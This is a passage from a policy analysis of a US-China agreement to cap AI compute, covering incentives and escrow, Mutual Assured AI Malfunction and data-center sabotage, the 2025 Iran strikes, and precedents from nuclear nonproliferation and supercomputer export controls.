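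Market access, shared revenue and an equal vote look more likely to keep a self-sufficient China in the agreement than old models or rented chips. But none of them is likely to be enough if the United States ignores its own cap. Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade China to stop developing its most advanced AI, and thinks Washington might also have to share power over its own systems. A cap that binds the United States too would be a smaller concession for China, so China should need smaller benefits to accept it.

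### When a benefit becomes a new dependence

A benefit that the giver can withdraw is useful for punishing a breach, but the giver can also withdraw it for other reasons. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country might come to rely on foreign AI systems for growth and public services, and then have to accept unrelated demands to keep access. Beijing would recognize this problem from its reliance on American chips.

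Dependence would also undermine the deal in Spaniel's model. If Chinese companies used American AI models for ten years and let their own development teams shrink, leaving the agreement would become less attractive, and Washington would have less reason to keep providing the benefits. Beijing might foresee this and refuse the models, or leave before its position weakened. Justen suggests that China could halt some frontier work without dismantling its program, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. An agreement that relies on benefits to keep China in should leave it with enough engineers, factories and monitored data centers to make the threat of restarting credible. It also needs inspections that would reveal a restart early.

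### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known agreement that paid reluctant states to join. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India could make CFCs themselves and expected to need many more as their people bought refrigerators. Both stayed out at first and asked for help paying for substitutes. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

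The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays the extra cost of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. Seven developed and seven developing countries run it. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most members of each group. This exact rule would not work in a compute agreement with only two leading members, but it shows that donors will sometimes give recipients an equal say over the money.

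The protocol also gives recipients some protection if the money doesn't come. A developing country can report that it has done what it could but cannot meet its obligations because of too little funding. The other members must then consider the case before they can start proceedings against it. A compute agreement could go further and raise China's chip limit by a set amount for each missed payment until Washington paid.

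The Montreal Protocol used trade measures to make staying outside costly. Members stopped trading CFCs with nonmembers and stopped importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that made its own CFCs could ignore the ban on supplies, but it still lost export customers, and it lost more each time another country joined. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a similar idea for AI, in which states could be certified only if they restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states.

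A trade ban to enforce AI limits would work best on chips, servers and cloud services, and would miss most of what companies produce with them. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they cannot tell whether an illegal AI model designed it. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a similar problem when they considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as some electronics. They decided that the ban was impractical.

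The incentives also differ in ways that make compute harder:

| | Ozone-destroying chemicals | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting back alone | the US government estimated large net benefits even if no other country followed | the leader loses its lead |
| Substitutes | companies developed replacements at moderate cost | nothing replaces compute for training large models |
| Gain from cheating | some cheap chemicals | possibly a military or economic advantage |
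| Harm from cheating | gradual, and mostly reversible over decades | possibly sudden and permanent |
| Effect of payment | a poorer country gets cleaner factories | a rival may get stronger |

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply, and the ozone layer suffered little lasting damage. A few years would be far too long to discover a forbidden training run. The protocol is good evidence that money and trade rules can persuade states to join even if they can make the controlled product themselves, but it provides little evidence about whether those incentives would restrain a state that expected cheating to make it the leading power.

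### Whether China could believe the payments

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two of the difficulties it identifies also apply to a promise of payment. American power might grow so much that a penalty that looks large today no longer matters, and American intentions might change with a new president or the experience of dominance.

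A government can "tie its hands" by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking a promise. One way is to make the promise publicly, so that voters and other states would hold it to account. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain. Chinese leaders also remember that the United States left the Iran nuclear deal while Iran was complying.

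Justen suggests a firmer arrangement, escrow, in which a neutral party holds a valuable deposit that a state loses if it breaks the agreement. If the United States owed China benefits worth 0.45 a year, the whole stream would be worth 4.5 with the same discounting, so an American deposit of 5 would make it unprofitable to default just to save money. But the deposit would hardly matter if an American breakthrough made leaving worth another 50. China should put up a similar deposit to give Washington the same protection.

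*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the two governments agree on how to divide power and resources before anyone knows who will win. It argues that both should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent to a 20 percent chance of everything. That preference might lead them to sign early, but the winner would still have no reason to share afterwards, and nobody has yet found a way to make the promise binding.

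Patell and Guest point out that China may not need complete assurance. It might doubt that AI can give any country permanent dominance, or expect to catch up later. The American promise would then only have to hold until China's position improved. Promised payments are most believable when the United States is ahead but China could still do it serious harm by leaving.

### Whether payment rewards threats to leave

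Paying China more because it can leave looks like giving in to blackmail and could encourage more of it. Justen warns that states expecting to be paid for slowing down might speed up their AI programs to gain bargaining power. In the worked example, raising the later value of leaving from 4 to 5.5 raises the payment needed to make China stay by 1.35 a year, a stream worth 13.5. If China could raise the value of leaving that much with a chip program costing 10, the extra payments would more than cover the cost, even if China never used the chips.

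Payments for destroying a greenhouse gas went wrong in a similar way. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories, mainly in China and India, earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant. The credits sold for many times the cost of destroying the gas, and some factories appear to have made extra refrigerant to have more gas to destroy. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

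The Multilateral Fund limits this temptation by refusing to pay for the conversion of factories built after July 1995. A compute agreement could also set a cutoff date and base China's benefits on the chipmaking capacity it had then. But China's factories may improve for ordinary commercial reasons, until the fixed benefits are worth less than what China would gain by leaving. Scheduled increases in the benefits would help, as they would for the cap itself.

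Washington could exploit the arrangement too. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state might impose new trade controls and then offer to lift them as a "benefit". The cutoff date should therefore bind both governments, so that China gets no payment for factories built after it and the United States gets no credit for lifting restrictions imposed after it.

Other countries would see what China received. If only states able to threaten a breakout received payments, India or the United Arab Emirates would have a reason to acquire that ability. Plan A would reward any country that follows the rules, even if it could do little damage by breaking them. This would cost more than paying China alone, but it would give countries without a large AI program less reason to start one.

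## Threatening sabotage or force in place of a chip cutoff

If benefits fail to keep a self-sufficient China under its cap, the United States could still threaten to disable the data centers where a forbidden training run would take place. China could make the same threat against American data centers, and neither country would need to control the other's chip supply. Both the MIRI draft and Plan A allow for such attacks.

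### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state in sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it could destroy them all. Rivals would be in danger either way, so they would disable any state's project to build superintelligence before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

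The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would instead act before its rival finished a project. It would start with covert interference and could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities, giving the rival a chance to back down at each step. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states will make such threats whether or not anyone recommends them. It proposes that governments make the threats less dangerous by telling each other which projects they would attack, leaving data centers vulnerable, and gradually adding inspections.

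In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These estimates are for a race to superintelligence, and a government would probably be less willing to attack over an ordinary breach of a compute cap.

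The threat can hold a state to a cap only if the side making it can detect a violation and both sides agree on what counts as one. The threatening side must be able to reach the data centers, and any retaliation must stay limited. The threatened state must also believe it will be safe if it complies.

### Knowing when to attack

Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems develop their successors without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that companies will approach this line in steps too small to justify an attack, and that very little time may remain once they cross it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put superintelligence months to years after such research begins. They add that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response,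 without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

But AI companies automate a little more of their research all the time, so they could cross a vague line without noticing, whereas nobody takes down a power grid gradually in the course of normal business. A cap on training runs is much more definite. For this reason, MIRI recommends drawing the red line earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centers, although this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

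Governments may also misread what they see. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold 2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service while Washington mistakes it for a race to superintelligence. Governments may also miss an advance in algorithms that needs few new chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior US officials in January 2025.

A rough calculation shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is breaking the cap. Intelligence agencies would raise an alarm in 80 percent of those cases, but also in 10 percent of the years when the rival is complying. The share of alarms that are real is then

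0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 30 percent

A government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a state that had complied with the agreement. But if inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1 percent, about 81 percent of alarms would be real.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that the state can monitor, and the state can't monitor it without the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure. A compute agreement avoids the problem if the parties admit inspectors first and hold force in reserve, but the problem returns if the inspectors have to leave.

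### Reaching the data centers

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already disrupt frontier AI projects. The projects rely on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat, and security at most laboratories is lax. Barnett agrees that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers.

Sabotage may only delay a project, however. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have. If an attack disabled 11 percent of a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 29-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would take less than four extra days. To stretch the run to a year, the attackers would have to keep about 92 percent of the chips out of use. The comparison is rough because a training run is more fragile than a hall of separate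 centrifuges, but developers can restart a run from a saved copy. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them.

An attack also has to come before the training run ends. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, as Barnett points out, so destroying the data center afterwards would not remove the danger.

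Spreading chips over more sites makes the threat weaker still. Suppose an attack on any one site has an 80 percent chance of success, and each site could finish the forbidden run alone:

| Sites | Chance of disabling all of them | If hardening cuts success at each site to 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1% | almost none |

At the end of 2025, China had computing power equal to about 2 million H100s, enough for twenty sites of 100,000 each. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might stop one known project but not keep a country from trying again elsewhere.

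The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy hardening as evidence of hostile intent, and they add that hardening would take time and money a rival could otherwise spend on research. Mazarr, a RAND researcher, wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, arguing that nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to win by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict.

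Delaney notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work might advise against the strongest cybersecurity for data centers, but weak security would also let in criminals and other governments. Mazarr's advice only partly suits a compute agreement. Scattering and concealing chips would make them harder to count, but thicker walls and air defenses around a declared site would not. An agreement could allow these defenses if it relied mainly on reciprocal caps for enforcement, not on the threat of attack.

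### How sabotage compares with a chip cutoff

| | Chip cutoff | Covert disruption | Open strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | months or years | possibly days, after long preparation | hours or days after the decision |
| Can the sender undo it? | yes, though customers may not return | no, but the target can often repair the damage | no |
| Cost to the sender | lost sales and trade retaliation | exposure of its methods; similar attacks in return | attacks on its own data centers, or war |
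| Risk of escalation | fairly low | moderate, and hard to predict | high |
| Effect on a state that makes its own chips | little | unchanged, if the site is within reach | unchanged, if the site is within reach |

The main advantage of sabotage is speed, but escalating slowly loses much of it. If a government spent two weeks on each of three milder steps before ordering a strike, a 29-day training run would already have ended. Skipping steps would save time, but a false alarm would then do more harm. A government can lift a mistaken chip cutoff and compensate the buyer, but it can't undo deaths from a mistaken strike.

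Critics also worry that nobody could tell who was behind a covert attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if its owner never finds out who is responsible. That may be true in an open race, but under an agreement the owner has to know which rule it broke and how to make the attacks stop. Otherwise it might blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary equipment failure for an attack. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because Russia can't compete otherwise. A Russian attack could therefore start a crisis between Washington and Beijing even if both were keeping their agreement.

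Secret access to the other side's systems is also dangerous because both sides could then expect to win a confrontation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a state might enter one without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it.

### How a threat can end inspections

Inspections would also help a rival choose targets, which could lead a state to refuse them. Suppose the state would lose 10 units from an attack and 2 from the secrets inspectors learn. If it refuses inspectors, it expects a 40 percent chance of attack, for an expected loss of 4. If admitting them cuts that chance to 10 percent, its expected loss is 3 (2 from lost secrets and 1 from the risk of attack), so it admits them. But if the inspectors' information makes an attack easier and the chance falls only to 25 percent, its expected loss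 is 4.5, so it refuses.

Threatening a more damaging attack doesn't necessarily help. In the second case, if the state would lose 20 in an attack, it would now admit inspectors, because it would expect to lose 7 by admitting them and 8 by refusing. But if it expected a 40 percent chance of attack whether or not it admitted them, no threat, however large, would give it a reason to open its sites.

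In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Karl Mueller divides the ways to avert a preventive attack into making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it, and reassuring or rewarding the potential attacker. MAIM relies on making an AI project likely to fail. To get inspectors in and keep them there, a government would also have to reassure the state it is threatening.

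### What happened in Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. It dropped its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

Officials disagreed about the results. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, found that the strikes had set Iran back only a few months. In early July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. Some of these estimates may be compatible, because Iran could restart a few centrifuges long before it could replace everything it had lost.

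Nobody outside Iran could settle the matter, because inspectors lost access. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July, and the agency's remaining inspectors left two days later. Some returned to undamaged sites from August, and Iran agreed in September on a way to restore wider access. It abandoned that arrangement in November, after the old UN sanctions had returned. Inspectors had still not visited the bombed enrichment plants, and the IAEA could no longer verify where Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was. The agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of it just before the attacks, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

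The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first strikes. The Pentagon had estimated that Iran would still be recovering from those strikes at that point. The two governments may have had aims beyond the nuclear program, but the delay from the first attack had not ended the confrontation. More bombing could destroy more buildings and equipment, but only inspectors or very good intelligence could establish how much uranium had survived.

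The attacks gave Iran conflicting incentives. Rebuilding its plants openly would invite another attack. But Iran was attacked twice when it had no nuclear weapons, and no one has bombed the nuclear sites of North Korea, which has them. An Iranian leader could reasonably conclude that a hidden bomb would be safer than a visible program that stopped short of one.

The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel's first strikes, so Iran is not a clear case of a state being attacked despite complying. But inspectors were still working in the country, and Iran was due to hold another round of talks with the United States that weekend. Beijing could see the strikes as a warning that neither inspections nor negotiations would protect it.

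Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly reply that a delay is often enough. They want MAIM to delay a dangerous project for some years while governments build a better system, and even a one-year setback might matter a great deal in AI. Chips are also harder to use in secret than uranium is to store, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 100 megawatts of power. But the delay helps the attackers only if they use it to get inspectors back, and in Iran the first strikes had the opposite effect.

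### Threatening a nuclear-armed state

China can threaten to destroy American cities, which Iran could not do when it answered the 2025 attacks with missiles. Fearon argues in the RAND collection that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a state confident that it could destroy a well-prepared nuclear force in a first strike. A nuclear-armed state can also respond to a threat to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. The United States therefore has much less power to coerce China by force than it had to coerce Iran, and China faces the same limit in coercing the United States.

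Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Washington could add to that fear by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a milder policy of committing to specific responses, such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences, if another state steals American models or attacks AI infrastructure. Either policy would help protect American data centers, but would also make it harder for China to enforce a cap on American compute by threatening to attack them.

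Fearon's argument also weakens the case for attacking at all. If nuclear weapons still protect a country that falls behind in AI, the country has less reason to risk war over a rival's data center. An article from LawAI, a legal think tank, reaches a similar conclusion, but warns that states would take great risks to preserve nuclear deterrence if advanced AI did threaten it. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might threaten deterrence in this way.

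Governments may have to decide without knowing who is right. Mueller expects leaders' beliefs about AI to matter more than its real abilities, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues described the likely result of MAIM as a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce them. This is a good argument for warnings and inspections, but a compute agreement can include both without relying on attacks.

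Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI programs. India and Pakistan made a similar pledge about their nuclear facilities in 1988 and have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. A compute agreement could give the same protection to every data center that its owner has declared and opened to inspectors. In the earlier example, if the pledge reduced the chance of attack after inspection from 25 to 5 percent, the expected loss from admitting inspectors would fall from 4.5 to 2.5, below the 4 from refusing them. A site that its owner closed to inspectors would lose this protection, but the other side should respond first by lifting its own cap, since it can reverse that if the suspicion proves wrong.

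## Checking the design against nuclear and supercomputer controls

Suppliers have lost control of dangerous technology before. India, Brazil, Argentina and Japan mastered techniques that can produce material for nuclear bombs, and India and China built supercomputers after the United States limited what it would sell them. India now has about 190 nuclear warheads, while Brazil, Argentina and Japan have none. Each country's goals and what it stood to lose explain more of that difference than the export controls do.

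### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and heavy water from the United States. The main nuclear exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to coordinate their export controls. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, French diplomats at first warned of "political dangers", but France joined after Kissinger, the US secretary of state, gave it assurances. From 1992 the group's rules barred most nuclear sales to countries like India that refused to put all their nuclear sites under safeguards, which are inspections and accounts that verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

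The embargo came too late to keep India from making bombs. India already had its own plant for separating plutonium, and in 1985 it started a large reactor to produce more. It tested weapons in 1998. But it still needed foreign uranium for electricity. PNNL's *India's Worsening Uranium Shortage* (2007), a report from a US government laboratory, attributes the shortage to the NSG's restrictions and to domestic mines that could not meet demand. India's heavy-water reactors went from running at 80 percent of capacity in 2002–03 to 50 percent in 2007–08.

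India's Comptroller and Auditor General found in its *Performance Audit on Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008) that much of this damage was self-inflicted. It reported that India had enough uranium in the ground to run 10,000 megawatts of reactors for 40 years, but the atomic energy department was slow to open mines, built too few mills to process the ore, and sought approval for four more reactors when it knew that fuel would be short. The embargo therefore hurt for as long as India managed its uranium badly. A supplier can't count on such mismanagement, because the other government can correct it.

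In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exempted India from the rule. *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India had agreed to do: separate its civilian sites from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards, keep its moratorium on nuclear tests, control its exports, and not sell enrichment or plutonium-separation technology to countries without it. In return, NSG members could sell to the safeguarded sites. Under the separation plan, 14 of India's 22 reactors would come under safeguards by 2014.

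The exchange did what it was meant to do. Imported fuel raised the use of India's reactors to as much as 70 percent, Business Standard reported, and India has not tested a weapon since 1998. But the waiver did not limit how many weapons India could have. NTI's *India Nuclear Overview* cites an estimate by SIPRI, a Swedish institute, of 130 to 140 warheads in 2019. By January 2026, SIPRI's estimate had risen to about 190, according to Outlook Business' *India's Nuclear Arsenal Expands* (2026), an increase of roughly eight a year.

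Critics of the waiver pointed out that every ton of imported uranium burned in an inspected reactor left a ton of Indian uranium for other uses. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates in its *Countries* profile that India has separated 9.9 tonnes of plutonium (plus or minus 5.3) from uninspected power reactors and 0.4 tonnes from inspected ones.

Selling chips to China for inspected data centers could have the same effect. Suppose China makes 1.5 million chips a year and its companies need 1.4 million for ordinary services, which leaves 100,000 for a secret project. If it imports 400,000 chips and uses them all in inspected data centers, they can replace 400,000 Chinese chips in ordinary service. The secret project could then have 500,000 chips, even though inspectors would find every imported chip where it should be. The effect would be smaller while Chinese companies are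 short of chips, since they would use most of the imports to serve more customers. Once China can meet its ordinary demand, inspections that cover only imported chips or only civilian sites would do little to limit the total.

The waiver also gave suppliers something to withhold again, since India could lose its imported fuel if it conducted another nuclear test. But the suppliers weakened that threat by calling for consultations if a member thinks circumstances require them, rather than an automatic cutoff. The Arms Control Association reported that other assurances would help India keep its foreign supplies even after another test. A compute agreement that makes a self-sufficient state want foreign supplies again should specify which breach stops deliveries and limit how much the state may stockpile beforehand.

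### Mutual inspection between Brazil and Argentina

In 1978, the Carter administration stopped providing enriched uranium for Argentina's five small research reactors because Argentina would not accept safeguards on all its nuclear work. In November 1983, Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium itself. Its atomic energy chief called this a legitimate reaction to the cutoff. The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) noted that Argentina had long wanted a complete fuel cycle outside safeguards. The CIA thought officials had timed the announcement to protect their budget from the incoming civilian government. The cutoff may have motivated Argentina's enrichment work, given officials a way to justify it, or both.

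Brazil had a similar experience. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply it with the full range of nuclear technology, but the United States pressed West Germany to withhold the most sensitive parts. The experimental enrichment process that Brazil did receive proved uncompetitive. Brazil's armed forces secretly developed their own methods, and in 1987 the government announced that it could enrich uranium.

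West German diplomats had already suggested a regional inspection agency in 1974, and Paul Findley, a US congressman, had suggested in 1977 that Brazil and Argentina inspect each other. Brazil turned down both ideas. Its president had written in 1974 that nuclear cooperation with Argentina would have to wait until the two countries settled other disputes, above all one over dams on the Paraná River. They settled the dam dispute in 1979. Each country later told the other about its enrichment breakthrough before announcing it, and in 1987 and 1988 their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants.

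In 1991 Brazil and Argentina created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The archival study *A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025) explains why they wanted a separate agency. The original plan was for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants, but negotiators realized that reporting any irregularity would mean one government directly accusing the other. A joint agency could investigate first. It could also serve as a buffer between the two countries and the IAEA, which some Brazilians distrusted and suspected of exposing them to industrial espionage.

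Argentine specialists inspect Brazilian sites for ABACC, and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. Dunlap (2022) explains in *ABACC to the future* that most of these inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry and serve the agency only during missions, so they know the equipment well. Laboratories in one country may analyze samples from the other. The agency costs about $5 million a year, which the two countries split equally. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records 112 inspections at 76 sites and no evidence of a violation. The agency therefore costs about $66,000 a year per site.

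A joint agency for compute could copy the procedure for handling irregularities. Under the MIRI draft, a disputed finding goes to an Executive Council, where either government can block it. A joint technical staff could first establish whether a failed check came from a broken sensor or a false record, before either government takes a public position. It would be harder to copy the practice of having each country's engineers inspect the other's facilities. A Brazilian engineer learns little of military or commercial value at an Argentine reactor, but a Huawei engineer could learn a lot at a factory that makes Nvidia's chips.

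How much the agency itself achieved depends on how dangerous the rivalry was. Some scholars think Argentina and Brazil each pursued nuclear technology as insurance against the other. But the University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina-Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded from interviews and documents that their political rivalry had never become a nuclear one. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, found that the military governments began cooperating partly to protect themselves from American pressure. Later, inflation and debt made secret programs hard to afford, and finance ministries worried that they were driving away foreign investors.

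Argentina's response to a hidden Brazilian site supports this reading. In 1986 news emerged that Brazil had dug shafts for a nuclear test at Cachimbo, in the Amazon. Brazil denied their purpose until 1990. The Argentines knew about the shafts but kept negotiating. Spektor attributes this patience to their knowledge that Brazil's program was small and divided among competing armed services. American officials who discovered a hidden Chinese data center would have much less reason to be patient.

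The inspections also came slowly. Eight years passed between Argentina's enrichment announcement and the founding of ABACC, and the agreement that brought in the IAEA took effect only in 1994. The delay was tolerable because neither country was hurrying to build a bomb. An eight-year gap between Chinese self-sufficiency and working inspections would defeat the purpose of a compute agreement.

### Japan's unused capability

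Japan is the clearest case of a country that could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly and has chosen not to. In 1977 the Carter administration objected to the opening of a plant at Tokai that would separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States had a say because it had supplied the fuel. After months of negotiation, it allowed the plant to run on a limited scale. In 1988 a new agreement gave Japan advance consent for decades of plutonium separation. That agreement renewed automatically in 2018, and either side can now end it with six months' notice.

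Japan has also enriched uranium at Rokkasho since 1992. It still imports the uranium, so suppliers could eventually shut down its power reactors by withholding it, but they could not quickly take away the plutonium Japan already has. At the end of 2024 Japan owned about 44 tonnes of plutonium, with nearly 9 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The IAEA's rule of thumb is 8 kilograms per bomb, so the plutonium in Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs.

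The United States and the IAEA accepted Japan's capability and inspected it closely instead of trying to restore Japan's dependence. Japan has let the IAEA inspect more widely since 1999, and in 2018 it promised not to let its plutonium stock grow. Inspectors have found no diversion to weapons.

Japan's plants also show the limits of counting. Rokkasho's separation plant is designed to produce about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If inspectors' measurements were off by 1 percent, they could miss 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The IAEA therefore adds cameras, seals and an on-site laboratory. Inspectors of a large chip factory would have the same problem and less time to solve it. The IAEA aims to detect diverted separated plutonium within about a month, but in the earlier example 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Monthly visits to data centers would be too infrequent,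 so monitoring would have to be continuous.

Inspection alone probably does not explain Japan's restraint. The United States has promised to defend it, much of the public opposes nuclear weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and its economy depends on trade that a weapons program would put at risk. These conditions have been present together for decades, so the case doesn't show which of them are necessary for Japan's restraint, and one of them, American protection, does not apply to China.

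### Supercomputers and the rising threshold

Supercomputers are technically closer to AI chips than reactors are. In the 1980s, American and Japanese companies made nearly all of them, and the two governments coordinated their export rules. India wanted a Cray X-MP/24 to forecast the monsoon. The US government feared that India would also use it to design weapons, and in 1987 approved only a smaller model, the X-MP/14.

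India set up a state computing center the next year, and in 1991 the center introduced its own supercomputer, the PARAM 8000. It linked many small processors made by the British company Inmos. India could now build a supercomputer without Cray, but it still needed foreign chips, which it could buy because the suppliers had controlled only finished supercomputers and left the components on open sale.

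As ordinary computers improved, buyers everywhere could do the same. The United States responded by raising the performance level at which exports needed a license. For civilian buyers in countries such as India, China and Russia, the threshold rose from 7,000 million theoretical operations a second in 1996 to 190,000 million in 2002, a 27-fold increase. In 2000 the audit office of the US Congress judged the system ineffective, partly because users could link uncontrolled computers into powerful clusters.

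Washington then focused more on particular users. In 2015 it blocked sales of Intel chips to four Chinese supercomputing centers that it linked to nuclear weapons research. In June 2016 China's Sunway TaihuLight, built with Chinese processors, became the fastest supercomputer in the world. The ban removed any doubt about whether developing Chinese processors was worth the money, but it can't have started that effort, because China had completed a smaller machine with its own processors in 2011.

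These controls delayed some buyers, but they never led to an agreement on how much computing power India or China could have. Washington could set conditions only on the machines it sold. The case therefore shows the risk of relying on control over supply, but it provides no evidence about how to keep a self-sufficient state within a limit.

It also shows a problem with tying a compute cap to export rules. Suppliers have to raise an export threshold as more powerful chips become common, because they can't control what everyone can buy, but a safety threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. An agreement should therefore set the two thresholds separately from the start. With a single number, it would soon either restrict chips that anyone could get or permit training runs that had become dangerous.

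### What the statistics say about sanctions

Individual cases can mislead because researchers tend to study countries that caused trouble. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) compiles a worldwide record of US sanctions over nuclear weapons programs from 1950 to 2000. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have failed to halt programs already under way, but they have deterred countries that depended on the United States, economically or for their defense, from starting one. Miller, of Brown University, reports that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

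A selection effect can explain both findings. Suppose 20 governments want a nuclear bomb. Fifteen depend heavily on the United States, and the threat of sanctions keeps 14 of them from starting. The other one starts, is sanctioned and gives up. The remaining five depend little on the United States, so they start and keep going despite sanctions. Anyone who counts only the sanctions imposed will find one success in six and miss the 14 programs that the threat prevented.

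This finding weakens the case for replacing a chip cutoff against China with broader sanctions. China trades heavily with the United States but does not rely on it for defense, and its frontier AI programs are already under way. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programs they had begun, but both relied on American protection. Sanctions look more promising against other countries. A government that gets its chips, cloud services and security from the United States has strong reasons not to start a forbidden project, provided it hears the threat before it has invested much.

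Self-sufficiency is also a poor predictor of who builds weapons. About thirty countries have run a plant or laboratory that could enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and ten have built a bomb. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civilian nuclear programs give a country more technical ability but also make a secret weapons project easier to detect and sanctions more costly. A large commercial AI industry could likewise make sanctions more costly for China, especially if the industry had many foreign customers. But it would be less likely than a civilian nuclear program to expose a secret project, because a forbidden training run can look much like ordinary business and having the chips does not subject a country to inspections.

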